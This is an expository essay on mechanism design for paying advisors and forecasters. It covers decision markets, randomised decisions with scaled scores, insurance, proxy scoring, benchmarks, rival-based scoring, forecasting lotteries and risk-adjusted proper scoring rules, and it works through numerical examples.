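In a market, losses are always possible, because each trader receives the difference between her score and the previous trader's. Chen and colleagues describe a manager choosing between two developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and B an 80% chance, but an expert thinks A's chance is 70%. Suppose the manager has a 1% chance of hiring A, and a full point on the Brier score is worth $1,000. If the expert corrects A's forecast, she most likely earns nothing. If the manager hires A, she gains $7,000 when A is on time and loses $13,000 when A is late. Her expected gain is $10. Someone with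 the earlier risk-aversion coefficient of 0.0001 per dollar values the correction at minus $45. She would do best to move the forecast only to about 62%.

### How caution brings steering back

The outcome of the chosen option adds further risk, which the scaling also multiplies. If the score for option a has variance v_a, the total variance rises by Σ v_a/f_a.

When the chances are fixed and the advisor has exponential utility, her expected utility is a sum with one term per option, and the term for option a depends on her forecast only through e^(−(θ/f_a)s). She therefore chooses that forecast exactly as an advisor with risk aversion θ/f_a would under the unscaled rule. Under the quadratic rule, with a belief of 0.75 and θ = 0.01, she reports 0.68 for an option the company is certain to try, 0.64 for one with an even chance, 0.55 at 10% and 0.505 at 1%. The design exists to obtain forecasts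 for options the company rarely tries, but her reports for those options are close to 0.5, as if she knew almost nothing about them.

When the chances depend on her forecasts, the advisor can also manage her risk by influencing the draw. Suppose the company chooses the plant with the higher forecast with probability 0.99. If an advisor with θ = 0.01 reports honestly, her pay will almost always depend on solar, which is hard to predict, and she values the contract at 76.8. If she instead reports 0.2 for solar, the company will choose wind with probability 0.99, and she values the contract at 80.5. Her average pay falls by 9, but nearly all of that loss comes in the 1% of cases to which she gives little value.

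Very little risk aversion is enough for this. At θ = 0.0002, the lie is worth 116.0 to her, against 115.3 for the best she can do without steering. If the top score is $100, this θ is only twice the coefficient in the developer example. Such a small coefficient matters here because dividing by 0.01 has raised the largest payment to almost $10,000. The design is manipulation-proof for risk-neutral advisors, but with rare options it can easily fail for advisors who are not risk-neutral.

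### What the principal has to promise

The principal also bears risk, because she pays the multiplied scores. Chen and colleagues show that her worst-case loss has no limit if the chance of any option can come arbitrarily close to zero. For a principal with a fixed budget, they propose dividing the most she could owe on each option, before scaling, by the budget. The result is the smallest chance she can give that option without risking more than her budget. The remaining probability goes to the favourite, because the average payment to the experts is the same however she divides it. If she could owe $1,000 on each option before scaling and has $20,000, every option needs a chance of at least 5%. With ten options the favourite gets 55%, and with more than twenty no rule fits the budget.

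The manager also has to keep her promise to choose partly at random after hearing that one option is worse. Chen and colleagues admit that a manager who risks hiring the slower developer to preserve good incentives is "simply not credible", and they expect that practical use will need a more credible mechanism. If the experts suspect that she will ignore a draw she dislikes, they again have reason to mislead her.

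Shrinking all the scores would reduce both sides' risk but, as with small shares, would also give the advisor less reason to do costly research. The remaining proposals are to move the risk to someone else or to find a way to avoid the random draw.

### Shares with limited losses, and insurance

Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, replace scores with shares that traders buy. A share pays 1/f_a if the company selects option a and the named outcome occurs, and nothing otherwise. On average, a trader earns the same as she would under the scoring version for the same forecast, but she pays for her shares up front and can lose no more than she paid.

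Their worked example has two options with two outcomes each, a logarithmic rule and opening forecasts of 50%. A trader raises a forecast for the first option to 88% and one for the second to 73%, which costs her 2.05. Suppose the first option has a 1% chance of being chosen and her forecasts are correct. Under the scoring version she could owe 143, while under the share version she can lose only the 2.05. At θ = 0.1, her certainty equivalent improves from about −76 to −1.2. It is still negative, although her average profit is 0.44, because she loses the money she put into the first option unless that option is chosen. Even with correct forecasts, she loses money more than 99% of the time.

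The risk moves from the trader to the principal. In this example, her maximum loss on the trade rises from 57 to 198. Wang and Pfeiffer point out that she also can't set aside enough money beforehand, because traders may buy any number of shares in an option that ends up with a small chance of being chosen.

Insurance could cover that loss. Wang (2020), in *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules*, proposed a risk-neutral third party who charges the principal an amount I for an option that has probability f of being chosen, and pays back I/f if it is chosen. The contract costs nothing on average. If the principal buys it with the money traders paid for their shares, her worst-case loss no longer depends on how many shares they hold. Wang and Pfeiffer accept that real insurers would want a fee, but think a small one could be worth paying because the principal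 could then choose the favourite more often.

These contracts protect the principal, but an insurer could protect the advisor in the same way. In the example with two certain scores of 1, she would pay the insurer 98 if wind were drawn and receive 0.99 if solar were drawn, leaving her with 2 either way. She would still gain from accurate forecasts because she would hedge only against the draw, unlike a shareholder who weakens her own incentive by hedging against the project's result.

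Chen and Kash's general formula allows a payment rule with this insurance built in. Let m_b be the average score that the advisor's own forecast implies for option b, and pay her

Σ m_b + (s − m_a)/f_a

when option a comes up and scores s. The average payment is the same as before for any belief and any report, so a risk-neutral advisor is still honest. An honest advisor now expects the same pay whichever option comes up, and only the surprise in the outcome is scaled. With a 1% chance of wind, an advisor with θ = 0.0002 values the solar and wind contract at 150.6, up from 114.8 for honest reports under plain scaling, and the lie about solar is worth only about 130 to her.

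The outcome can still ruin her. If the company builds wind and it succeeds against the odds, which happens once in 400 draws, she owes about 3,600. An advisor with θ = 0.01 would value this contract at about −3,000, compared with 76.8 under plain scaling, even though this contract has far lower variance. Insuring the draw helps advisors who are slightly risk-averse and can absorb a rare large loss, but it would drive away the more cautious advisors whom the scaling already hurts most.

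### Scoring on something the choice cannot change

The company would not need a random draw if it could score its advisors on something it will see whichever plant it builds. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, suggest using the decision maker's own private evidence. Suppose the company has a noisy signal about one of the plants, such as the result of a small internal study. The advisors forecast the signal, and the company pays them for accuracy. It then combines their forecasts with the signal and chooses the best plant. Its choice does not affect their pay, so no advisor gains by steering it.

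An honest advisor can still lose when the signal contradicts her evidence. In one example, an advisor has favourable evidence about the first option, but the principal's signal about it is unfavourable. The principal rightly picks the second option, and the advisor receives a negative score because her report moved the forecast away from what the signal turned out to be.

Noise in the principal's signal also weakens the advisor's reward. In their simulation, a signal is favourable with probability 2/3 if the option would succeed and 1/3 if it would fail. Starting from even odds, an advisor with one favourable signal should put the chance of success at 2/3 but the chance that the principal's signal agrees at only 5/9. Her average gain from an honest Brier-scored forecast is (1/18)², a ninth of the (1/6)² she could earn if the company scored her on the outcome. Multiplying the payments by nine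 restores the average and raises the standard deviation to about 0.50. Scaled pay for an option with a 10% chance of being chosen gives the same average and standard deviation. On these numbers, a moderately informative proxy is about as risky for the advisor as a one-in-ten draw, and the company never has to build the worse plant.

Wang and Pfeiffer suggest two options for a principal who has no evidence of her own. She can give one advisor a share of the reward and use that advisor's signal to score the others, or she can score two advisors against each other. All three versions need independent signals, and the second and third fail if the advisors collude. In the simulation, three learning programs took about five million rounds to reach decisions as good as those of a model that had all the evidence. The programs maximised average scores, so the simulation tests the incentive but not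 the effect of the risk on advisors.

*Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) puts these remedies into a common framework for settings where language models collect and judge paid advice. The advice may influence the decision, but it should not influence the evidence that later determines the advisor's pay in any other way. Della Penna calls this settlement factorization. Ordinary proper scoring also requires that the advisor's report cannot change the probabilities of what she is scored on. That condition fails when the company follows her advice and sees only the result of the plant it built. The company can meet it by choosing partly at random and scaling up the pay, or by using a proxy fixed in advance, an independent audit, or a record of how every option would have turned out, if it can get one.

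Della Penna also calculates how much contamination the incentive can withstand. Let L be the range of possible payments, and let ε be the largest difference the contamination makes to the probability of any result. Contamination can then make a lie more attractive by as much as 2Lε, but no more. With payments between 0 and 100 and an ε of 1%, the incentive is guaranteed to deter only lies that would have cost the advisor more than 2 on average without contamination. Under the quadratic rule, it may fail to deter forecasts up to 0.14 away from her belief. Scaling up the payments doesn't help, because L grows with them.

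Random audits help. If the principal uses the clean evidence with probability p and the cheaper, contaminated evidence otherwise, ε is multiplied by 1 − p. She randomises only how she grades the advice, not the decision, and doesn't have to scale up the payments. However, this requires clean evidence, which may not exist for the plant she rejected. The bound also applies to average pay, so a risk-averse advisor may still object to noise in perfectly clean evidence.

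### A decision market on 41 experiments

Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues tried the design with real money in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*. They wanted to know which of 41 social science experiments would hold up if repeated, and let a market decide which to repeat. Each trader received 100 tokens, worth $50, and could bet on every study. The researchers promised to replicate the 12 studies with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and 2 drawn at random from the remaining 17.

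In the top and bottom groups, a correct share paid one token. Each study in the middle group had a 2 in 17 chance of selection, so a correct share in one of the two selected studies paid 17/2 = 8.5 tokens. Shares in the other 15 studies, which nobody replicated, paid nothing. A trader who put $5 into a middle study at a price of 0.50 got about 19 shares. Those shares would pay $81 if the study was selected and the trader was right, about a 6% chance at even odds. The average return on a share was the same as in the extreme groups, but the standard deviation was four times as large.

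Ten of the market's 12 highest-priced studies replicated, compared with 4 of its 12 lowest-priced. Final prices had a correlation of 0.51 with the results, but the traders' average answers to an unpaid survey before trading had a correlation of 0.48. The market's average absolute error was somewhat smaller than the survey's, at 0.35 against 0.42, while the difference in Brier scores was too small to tell from chance. Holzmeister and colleagues conclude that a simple poll may be a practical substitute for the market.

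The project shows that a principal can keep the promise to choose partly at random when a draw requires only two extra replications and the multiplier is 8.5. It is weak evidence that the scaled pay made anyone more honest, because all the traders faced the same pay rule and the survey suggests that researchers with no stake in the choice give fairly good answers without any pay.

It also doesn't settle whether risk keeps honest people away. Of the 289 people who signed up, 162 traded, but everyone first had to complete the survey on all 41 studies, which could account for many of the dropouts. The number of traders per study ranged from 35 to 98, but familiarity with the topic could explain that range as easily as the pay could. Most importantly, the organisers provided the $50. A trader whose study wasn't selected lost tokens she had been given, whereas the expert who corrects developer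 A's forecast could owe $13,000 of her own money.

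## The case for paying by comparison with a benchmark or a rival

Under every rule so far, an honest advisor's pay depends partly on luck. If electricity prices collapse and the new solar plant loses money, an advisor with a share in it loses too, even though nobody could have foreseen the collapse. The company could remove some of that luck by paying her for how far the plant's profit beats a benchmark that the same collapse would hit, such as the average profit of solar plants elsewhere. Or it could hire two advisors to forecast the same plant and pay each for being more accurate than the other. Either comparison cancels the luck that the advisor shares with the benchmark or rival, but it also exposes her to luck that affects only the benchmark or rival.

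### When a benchmark lowers the risk

Let Y be the result of the chosen option and B the result of the benchmark, and suppose the advisor receives a fixed multiple of Y − B. The variance of the difference is

Var(Y − B) = Var(Y) + Var(B) − 2Cov(Y, B).

Subtracting the benchmark's result from the project's result, Y, gives a variance smaller than Var(Y) only if the covariance of the two results exceeds half the benchmark's variance. Their correlation has to be above 0.5 if they are equally variable, and above 0.25 if the benchmark's standard deviation is half the project's.

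The risky option from the earlier example has an average profit of $10 million and a standard deviation of $2 million. If the advisor receives ten shares in it, each paying $1,000 per $1 million of profit, and her risk aversion is again 0.1 per thousand dollars, her risk premium without a benchmark is $20,000. The table shows the premium after the company subtracts an equally variable benchmark.

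| Correlation with the benchmark | Premium, whole benchmark subtracted | Premium, best fraction subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | $28,000 | $18,200 |
| 0.5 | $20,000 | $15,000 |
| 0.8 | $8,000 | $7,200 |

The best fraction of the benchmark to subtract is Cov(Y, B)/Var(B), and subtracting that much never adds risk. But the company needs to know the correlation to calculate the fraction, and for a new kind of plant it may have to guess.

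A benchmark also changes which option the advisor prefers. Without one, she values ten shares in the risky option at $80,000 and ten shares in a certain $9 million at $90,000, so she recommends the certain option. If the company subtracts a benchmark that has a correlation of 0.8 with the risky option, the certain option becomes risky for her, because her pay falls whenever the benchmark does well. Leaving aside the benchmark's average, which she gives up in either case, the risky option is now worth $92,000 to her and the certain one $70,000, so she recommends the risky option, which has the higher average profit.

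But suppose a third option tracks the benchmark exactly and earns $9.3 million on average. Her relative pay from it carries no risk, so it is worth $93,000 to her, and she recommends it over an option that earns $700,000 more. Paying her relative to the benchmark stops her from playing safe but gives her a reason to recommend options that imitate the benchmark.

### Why the rejected option cannot be the benchmark

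The benchmark has to be something the company will observe whichever plant it builds, and that neither the advice nor the decision can change. The profit of another firm's wind plant might do, if the plant is similar enough. The most natural benchmark for a choice between two plants is the plant the company turned down, but nobody sees its profit. If the company uses the advisor's own forecast for that plant instead, she can raise her pay by making the forecast lower.

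Private equity is the exception mentioned earlier, since a firm can often see how the deals it declined turned out. In the symmetric case that Keppo and Li study, the best contract pays the analyst a single bonus if she recommends a deal that returns more than a high threshold or advises against one that returns less than a low threshold, and nothing otherwise.

She can never lose money under this contract, but her pay still depends heavily on luck. In a numerical example from Keppo and Li, a good deal returns 2 with probability 3/5, and 1 or 0 with probability 1/5 each. A bad deal returns 0 with probability 3/5, and 1 or 2 with probability 1/5 each. If the bonus depends on the two extreme returns, an analyst who is always right about which deals are good receives it 60% of the time, compared with 40% for one who knows nothing.

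### What benchmarks do in fund managers' pay

The theory of benchmark pay is most developed for investment funds, where the manager acts on her own advice. Some funds charge a "fulcrum" fee, which rises when the fund beats a stated index and falls at the same rate when it lags. Two models of such fees lead to quite different conclusions about the manager's risk.

Dybvig, Farnsworth and Carpenter (2009), in *Portfolio Performance and Agency*, consider a manager who can work to obtain a private signal about the market. Her effort determines the probability ε that the signal is informative, and she can't tell whether it is. She and the investor both have logarithmic utility. If the investor could observe her effort, the best fee would be a fixed share of the fund. If he can observe the signal but not the effort, the best fee is proportional to

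R_P + k(R_P − R_B),

where R_P is the fund's return, k sets the size of the bonus, and R_B is the return on the portfolio that an investor without the signal would hold.

In this model, the benchmark increases the manager's exposure to her own information. The best portfolio is a mixture, R_P = εR_I + (1 − ε)R_B, where R_I is the return from trading on a signal that is certain to be informative. In one numerical example, ε is 0.5 and k is 1, which makes the fee proportional to R_I. The manager knows her signal has an even chance of being worthless, but her fee varies as if she had bet on it with complete confidence. This exposure makes her work to improve the signal.

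It also gives her a reason to understate her signal if the investor can't observe that either, because the fund then trades less boldly and her fee varies less. Dybvig and colleagues connect this to "closet indexers", managers who charge for active management while staying close to the index. To get an honest report, the investor has to offer an extra reward for acting on strong signals. In the paper's example, an investor who can observe both effort and signal does as well with 100 as an uninformed investor does with 104.2. The figure falls to 101.5 if he can't observe the effort and to 100.6 if he can't observe either, so most of the value of the manager's information is lost.

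Sotes-Paladino and Zapatero (2022), in *Carrot and Stick*, reach a more cheerful result. They find that investors can add a fulcrum fee at no extra cost, because the manager needs no compensation for the risk of lagging behind the benchmark. Suppose she receives a fraction k of the fund's final value W, plus a fraction α of its lead over a benchmark portfolio worth Y. Her fee is

kW + α(W − Y) = (k + α)W − αY.

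She can put a fraction α/(k + α) of the fund into the benchmark and the rest into the portfolio she would have chosen without one. If that portfolio would have turned the whole fund into M, the fund is now worth (kM + αY)/(k + α), and her fee is kM, which doesn't depend on the benchmark. In some of their calculations, α is half of k, so she starts with a third of the fund in the benchmark.

The investors gain because she changes the fund to protect her fee. If they want more risk than she does, they can choose a very risky benchmark, and she will move the fund towards it. In one case, the best benchmark holds 185% of its value in shares, using borrowed money, while the passive fund the investors would choose for themselves holds 106%. The benchmark can't reflect her private signal, so it pulls the fund away from the best use of her information. Even so, Sotes-Paladino and Zapatero find that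 for some pairs of investor and manager, the investors keep at least 98% of the information's value to them.

This depends on the manager being able to trade continuously in a complete market, where she can offset any risk. The fee must also be symmetric, and she must already have her information. Sotes-Paladino and Zapatero leave out the problem of motivating her to gather it, which explains much of the difference between the two models. The trades that remove the manager's benchmark risk also undo the incentive that Dybvig and colleagues want the fee to provide, which is why they insist on restricting what she can trade.

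The energy company's advisor is in a worse position than either manager. The company will build one whole plant, so she can't protect her fee by having it put a third of the investment into an index instead. If the benchmark is a traded asset, she could offset its effect on her fee by trading it with her own money, but that would only undo the company's subtraction of the benchmark. Otherwise she bears the relative risk, and whether the comparison helps her depends on the condition on the covariance.

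### Scoring advisors against each other

A second advisor can supply a benchmark that always concerns the chosen plant. In Hudson's rule, advisor i receives

s_i − (average score of the other advisors) + c,

where s_i is the ordinary proper score for her forecast of the option the company takes, and c is a constant. If c is zero, the payments add up to zero. The company takes the most favourable forecast it has for each option, and then chooses the option that looks best.

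Suppose two advisors share the usual beliefs of 0.5 for solar and 0.25 for wind, and the company uses the quadratic rule with a top score of 100. If one of them falsely reports 0.2 for solar, the company still builds solar because the other reports 0.5, and the liar scores 9 points less than her rival on average. If both report 0.2, the company builds wind and they tie, but either could then gain an average of 9 points on the other by truthfully reporting 0.5 for solar.

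Hudson generalises this by looking at equilibria, sets of reports where no advisor can gain by changing only her own. The proof assumes that all the advisors know the true probabilities. It starts with a lemma that every advisor's expected pay in equilibrium is zero when c is zero. Nobody can outscore a truthful advisor on average, so each can guarantee herself an expected pay of at least zero by being honest. Since the payments add up to zero, none can expect more than zero in equilibrium.

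The main theorem follows in two steps. First, suppose an advisor exaggerates a poor option so much that the company takes it. Another advisor could then report the truth about that option without changing the decision, because the company goes by the most favourable forecast. She would earn more than zero on average, which contradicts the lemma. Second, suppose an advisor understates the best option. Another advisor could report it truthfully, the company would take it, and she would again earn more than zero. So in every equilibrium the company takes the best option and all the advisors are honest about it. They have no incentive to lie about the other options, although the rule doesn't strictly reward honesty about them.

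The company also avoids the biggest drawback of choosing partly at random. Hudson shows that if the company is willing to try several options, it can get honest forecasts for all of them without giving any chance to options it considers terrible. It also doesn't have to scale up the scores for options it rarely chooses.

Hudson also proves that any symmetric scoring rule that achieves this result, with any decision rule, must have the zero-sum form. The company therefore can't give advisors who share the same information a positive average reward for accuracy. Their average pay has to come from the constant c.

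### What honest rivals stand to lose

If two honest advisors have identical information, they make identical forecasts and neither wins or loses anything, whatever happens to the plant. This is the only rule so far that rewards accuracy without exposing an honest advisor to risk. But a second advisor who knows exactly what the first one knows tells the company nothing new.

Advisors who are paid by comparison with a rival face risk as soon as their information differs. Suppose a project has a true 0.65 chance of success, and two advisors honestly report 0.7 and 0.6. Each is paid the difference between her quadratic score and the other's, where the top score is 1. The first advisor receives 0.16 − 0.09 = 0.07 if the project succeeds and 0.36 − 0.49 = −0.13 if it fails. Her pay averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.095. The second advisor's payments are the opposite, so she gains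 when the project fails.

For reports r₁ and r₂, the gap between the two payments is 2|r₁ − r₂|, while the gap for the first advisor scored alone is |2r₁ − 1|. Comparison therefore lowers an advisor's risk only if her report is closer to her rival's than to 0.5. This is the covariance condition again, with the rival's score as the benchmark. Here the first advisor's risk is half what it would be if the company scored her alone, and the second's is unchanged. An advisor who reports 0.5 would face no risk if scored alone, so comparison with any rival who disagrees makes her worse off.

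When advisors are paid by comparison with a rival, risk aversion also distorts their forecasts differently. A cautious advisor now shades her report towards the one she expects from her rival, rather than towards 0.5. With 100 units of pay per point and θ = 0.01, an advisor who believes the probability is 0.7 reports about 0.67 if she expects her rival to report 0.6, and about 0.76 if she expects 0.9. The company may think its advisors agree when they have only moved their reports closer together to reduce the risk to their pay.

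### Why the company must also pay a fee

Each advisor in the example might be happy to compete without a fee if she trusts her own forecast completely, because she then expects to win 1 unit on average at 100 units per point. But they can't both be right. An advisor who thinks her rival is honest and equally well informed should treat the disagreement as evidence and move her own estimate towards the rival's. If she moves it to 0.65, her expected gain is zero, but she still bears the risk.

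Economists use the same reasoning to explain why rational people who start from the same beliefs should not bet against each other merely because they have different information. The other person's willingness to bet suggests that she may know something that favors her side. If both advisors understand this, neither will accept a zero-sum contract if she dislikes risk even slightly. The advisors who still signed would mostly be those who overrate their own forecasts or enjoy gambling.

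A fixed fee can bring the honest advisors back, and it can be small when the advisors disagree only slightly. At θ = 0.01, the gamble between gaining 7 and losing 13 has a risk premium of 0.46. If the two reports were 0.9 and 0.4 and the true chance was still 0.65, the first advisor would gain 35 or lose 65, and the premium would be about 12. The company must therefore pay the largest fees when its advisors know very different things, which is also when a second opinion is most useful.

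The fee must also cover any research. Suppose an advisor can learn through research whether an event's chance is 3/4 or 1/4. If her rival does the research and she doesn't, she will report 0.5 and lose 6.25 on average. If her rival doesn't, she gains 6.25 on average by doing it. A risk-neutral advisor will therefore spend up to 6.25 on research, as she would under the ordinary quadratic rule. But if both do the research, they tie and earn nothing from the comparison, so the company has to pay for the same research twice through their fees.

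Fees make collusion attractive. In a zero-sum contest, two advisors can't both raise their average pay by working together, but they can both avoid the risk. If they agree to report the same number, each keeps her fee for certain, and if the number is 0.5, neither needs to do any research.

In Hudson's method for handling a very large number of options, the company splits them into halves, asks for forecasts of what will follow from choosing within each half, and repeats the process in the better one. The proof that this keeps the advisors honest relies on setting the constant c to zero. A single fee for signing up would not affect their incentives, but a constant included in each round's score might.

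### Steering returns when the rivals know different things

Hudson lists advisors with different information as an open problem for the theory. Such advisors can sometimes gain by misreporting. Suppose one advisor knows that solar's chance is 0.5 and wind's is 0.25, and that her rival will report 0.4 for solar and 0.45 for wind. If she is honest, the company builds solar, and she wins 1 on average at 100 units per point. If she instead reports 0.2 for solar, the highest forecast for solar is her rival's 0.4, so the company builds wind, and her honest report of 0.25 for wind wins her 4 on average.

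An advisor who is better informed than her rival wants the company to take the option her rival misjudges most, rather than the one that is easiest to predict. She can profit from this only if she has a fairly good idea of what her rival will report, which may be rare in practice. A very cautious advisor is instead tempted to steer the company toward an option on which she and her rival agree, because that makes her pay safest.

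### Paying a rival to find what was left out

All these rules assume that the company has already decided which outcomes the advisors should forecast. Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026), in *Decision-Relevant Predictions*, use competition to decide this too. In their example, a company can keep its old software or install a new version. It values the four possible outcomes at 10 for exceeding the target, 9 for meeting it, 5 for a minor failure and 0 for a major one. The probabilities of these outcomes, in the same order, are 0.05, 0.65, 0.25 and 0.05 for the old software and 0.45, 0.30, 0.05 and 0.20 for the new version. With full information, the old software is slightly better, with an expected value of 7.60 against 7.45.

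A shorter report could combine some outcomes. If the advisor merges the two good outcomes and the company assumes they are equally likely, the old software still comes out ahead, 7.90 to 7.38. If she also merges the two kinds of failure, the new version appears better, 7.75 to 7.40, because the company can no longer see how many of its failures are serious. Hudson and colleagues prove that no payment rule can in general give a single advisor a strict incentive to supply the simplest report that is still detailed enough. The company sees only the result of the option it takes, so it can't tell whether a missing detail would have changed its decision.

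Their solution is to add a second advisor, who may split the first advisor's proposed set of outcomes more finely. Let S₁ and S₂ measure the simplicity of the first and second advisors' versions, from 0 to 1. The first advisor receives 2S₁ − S₂, and the second receives the negative of that amount. If the extra detail changes the company's decision, the first advisor also pays the second 4 units. This penalty is more than the first advisor could gain by oversimplifying, so in equilibrium she gives the simplest version for which further detail would not change the decision, and the second advisor repeats it. In a longer form of the scheme, the first advisor can reply with still more detail and recover the penalty if the decision changes back.

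In equilibrium, the payments don't depend on chance. The first advisor receives S₁ and the second pays S₁, so an honest second advisor loses money every time unless the company gives her a fee of at least that amount. Assigning the roles at random would make each advisor's average payment zero, but each would then face an even chance of gaining or losing S₁.

The risk is far greater in the version that also asks for forecasts. Advisors might bend their forecasts to win the 4 units, so Hudson and colleagues increase the stakes on accuracy whenever the two sets of forecasts would lead to different decisions. They multiply the difference in scores by 8 and divide it by the lead each advisor expects on average from its own forecasts, using the smaller lead if the two differ. Suppose the advisors agree that wind's chance of success is 0.65 but report 0.7 and 0.6 for solar. Under the quadratic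 score, each expects a lead of (0.1)² = 0.01, so the multiplier is 800. If the company builds solar, the more optimistic advisor gains 56 units if it succeeds and loses 104 if it fails, while every other payment is only a few units.

Smaller disagreements produce larger gambles. If the reports for solar are 0.66 and 0.64, the multiplier is 20,000 and the gap between winning and losing is 800 units. This doesn't affect the advisors in the model, who are risk-neutral and share the same beliefs, so they never disagree in equilibrium. But this contract would be one of the riskiest in this literature for honest people with slightly different evidence about a close decision.

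Hudson and colleagues tested the simpler mechanisms on AI models. One model learned to show a judge an average of about 35 pixels per handwritten digit, and the judge still identified more than 98% of the digits. In another test, models proposed checks to help a judge choose between two pieces of code. Models whose instructions described the payment mechanisms proposed fewer checks and led to better choices than models that were simply asked for short, relevant lists. The experiments support the idea that competition can produce short and useful reports, but they don't measure how much competition harms an advisor who dislikes risk.

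### Prizes for the best forecaster

A company that doesn't want to collect money from losing advisors could offer a prize to the most accurate one. Forecasting websites often do something similar. Sempere (2020), in *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions*, points out that when a tournament rewards only the top few, trying to finish among them is not the same as trying to be accurate.

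Suppose you and one rival are forecasting whether a project will succeed. You believe the chance of success is 0.7 and expect your rival to report 0.75. If you honestly report 0.7, you get the better score only if the project fails, so you have a 30% chance of winning. If you report 0.8, you win if the project succeeds, so your chance is 70%. With more events and more forecasters, extreme reports often raise the chance of both a very high total score and a very low one, but finishing last pays no less than finishing second. Even a risk-averse forecaster therefore has a reason to exaggerate.

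Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2023), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, prove that no contest with a single prize can avoid the problem if the forecasts and outcomes completely determine the winner. Their remedy is a lottery in which better scores buy better chances. With two forecasters and scores between 0 and 1, the first can win with probability

1/2 + (s₁ − s₂)/2.

The advisor's chance of winning rises in proportion to her own score, so she maximises it by reporting what she believes. Risk aversion doesn't change this, because she either wins the prize or gets nothing, and anyone who prefers the prize wants the best chance of winning it. She also can't lose money.

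The lottery keeps a forecaster honest but makes her pay much more random. If the reports are 0.7 and 0.6, the first forecaster wins with probability 0.535 when the event happens and 0.435 when it doesn't. With a true chance of 0.65, each forecaster wins half the time. For a prize of 100, the standard deviation of her pay is 50, compared with 9.5 under the zero-sum score at 100 units per point. An advisor with θ = 0.01 values the lottery at 38, which is 12 less than its average. She values the zero-sum contract at only 0.46 less than its average, so the lottery's risk premium is about 26 times as large.

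For one event and two forecasters, Witkowski and colleagues show that, under mild technical conditions, no contest in which honesty is the best strategy can pick the more accurate forecaster more often than their lottery does. With many events, they hold a separate lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. Honesty is still the best strategy if what a forecaster knows about one event gives her no information about the others, and the chance that the best forecaster wins approaches 100% as the number of events grows.

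The more accurate forecaster's chance of winning the prize may approach certainty slowly as the number of events grows. Under the formula above, someone who always reports the true probability has only a 0.505 chance of winning each event against a rival who is always off by 0.1. She would need about 27,000 events to have a 95% chance of taking the prize. Against a rival who is always off by 0.3, she would still need about 330, and the energy company is building only one plant.

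## The case for payment rules that keep risk-averse advisors honest

Witkowski and colleagues use a lottery between forecasters that keeps the forecasters honest however much they dislike risk. A principal with a single advisor can use the same idea. If she knows how much the advisor dislikes risk, she can adjust the payments instead of using a lottery. On this view, an advisor who believes 0.75 but reports 0.68 is responding sensibly to a badly designed rule, and the principal should change the rule.

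### Adjusting the payments to a known attitude

Suppose the company knows that its advisor's utility from z dollars is √z. Under the quadratic rule, the company pays her 100S, where S = 1 − (r − x)² is her score for a report r and an outcome x. If it pays 100S² instead, her utility is 10S. Her expected utility is then highest when her expected score is highest, so she reports what she believes. Liu and Saona credit Fang, Stinchcombe and Whinston (2010) with the general method of paying the sum of money whose utility equals a proper score.

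For exponential utility and payments between 0 and 100, the recipe gives

s = −(1/θ) ln[1 − (1 − e^(−100θ))S].

An advisor with θ = 0.01 who reports her belief of 0.75 receives 89.80 after a success and 32.37 after a failure, which is worth 72.07 to her. Reporting 0.68, her best choice under the ordinary quadratic rule, is now worth 71.44, and reporting 0.5 earns a certain 64.26. The new payments rise faster at high scores because an extra dollar matters less to her when her payment is already high. Improving the score from 0.9 to 1 adds about 15.9, while improving it from 0 to 0.1 adds 6.5.

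The recipe depends on getting θ right. If a risk-neutral advisor receives the payments meant for θ = 0.01, she reports 0.87 when she believes 0.75. With the same payments and belief, an advisor with θ = 0.02 reports about 0.67, only a little better than the 0.64 she would report under the ordinary rule. The company can't rely on asking the advisor for her θ. She would claim to be risk-neutral, because the company pays less for any given score below the maximum the more cautious it thinks she is. Offerman and colleagues (2009) instead measure each person's risk attitude separately and adjust for it.

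Liu and Saona's first theorem describes every rule that keeps an advisor with a known θ honest. It works with the transformed payment A = e^(−θs), which falls as the payment s rises, so she wants A to be as small as possible on average. A report r fixes the value of A after a success and after a failure. For someone who believes the chance of success is q, the average is

qA(r, 1) + (1 − q)A(r, 0),

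which is a straight line when plotted against q. Each report has its own line. Honesty is optimal if, at every belief q, no line is lower than the one for the report q. The lower edge of a set of straight lines is always a concave curve, meaning one that never bends upwards. Liu and Saona therefore find that a rule is proper for this advisor exactly when there is a positive concave function G such that

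s(r, x) = −(1/θ) ln[G(r) + g(r)(x − r)],

where g(r) is the slope of a line that touches G from above at r. For the adjusted quadratic rule with θ = 0.01, G(q) is about 0.368 + 0.632q(1 − q). The theorem extends to any finite number of outcomes. As θ approaches zero, it leads back to Savage's classic description of proper rules for risk-neutral forecasters, published in 1971.

### The strongest reward for research

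Liu and Saona also ask which of these rules would make an advisor willing to pay the most for a piece of research when every payment must fall between fixed limits. The company knows her risk aversion and the starting odds, or prior, but not what the research would cost her.

The best rule is a choice between two bets. All reports below the prior earn one pair of payments, and all reports above it earn another. In terms of the theorem, G consists of two straight pieces that meet in a peak at the prior. This rule is best because any other concave G can be replaced with straight lines from its value at the prior to its values at 0 and 1. The new curve is the same at the prior, so an uninformed advisor is no better off, but it is lower or equal everywhere else, which is better for an informed advisor.

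If the prior is one half, the best rule pays 100 when the outcome she calls more likely occurs and nothing otherwise, whatever her risk aversion. Other priors require adjustment. Suppose wind's chance of success is 0.25, research is equally likely to raise it to 0.4 or lower it to 0.1, and θ is 0.01. The best rule pays her as follows:

| Her report | Payment if wind succeeds | Payment if wind fails |
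|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.25 or above | 100 | 54.72 |

She would spend up to 12.8 on the research, compared with about 3.0 under the adjusted quadratic rule. The best payments depend on the prior and on θ but not on how informative the research is, so the company doesn't have to know what she is likely to find.

Adjusting a rule that is optimal for risk-neutral advisors doesn't always produce the best rule for a cautious one. Another version of the two bets pays 33.33 if she reports below 0.25 and wind fails, 100 if she reports 0.25 or more and wind succeeds, and nothing otherwise. This version gives a risk-neutral advisor the best possible incentive, and she would spend up to 10 on research. After the adjustment for θ = 0.01, a cautious advisor would spend only up to 7.8. Liu and Saona's rule does better because it adds money that she gets after a failure whatever she reports.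 This raises her average score, and a given improvement in that average is worth more to a cautious advisor with exponential utility when the average is already high.

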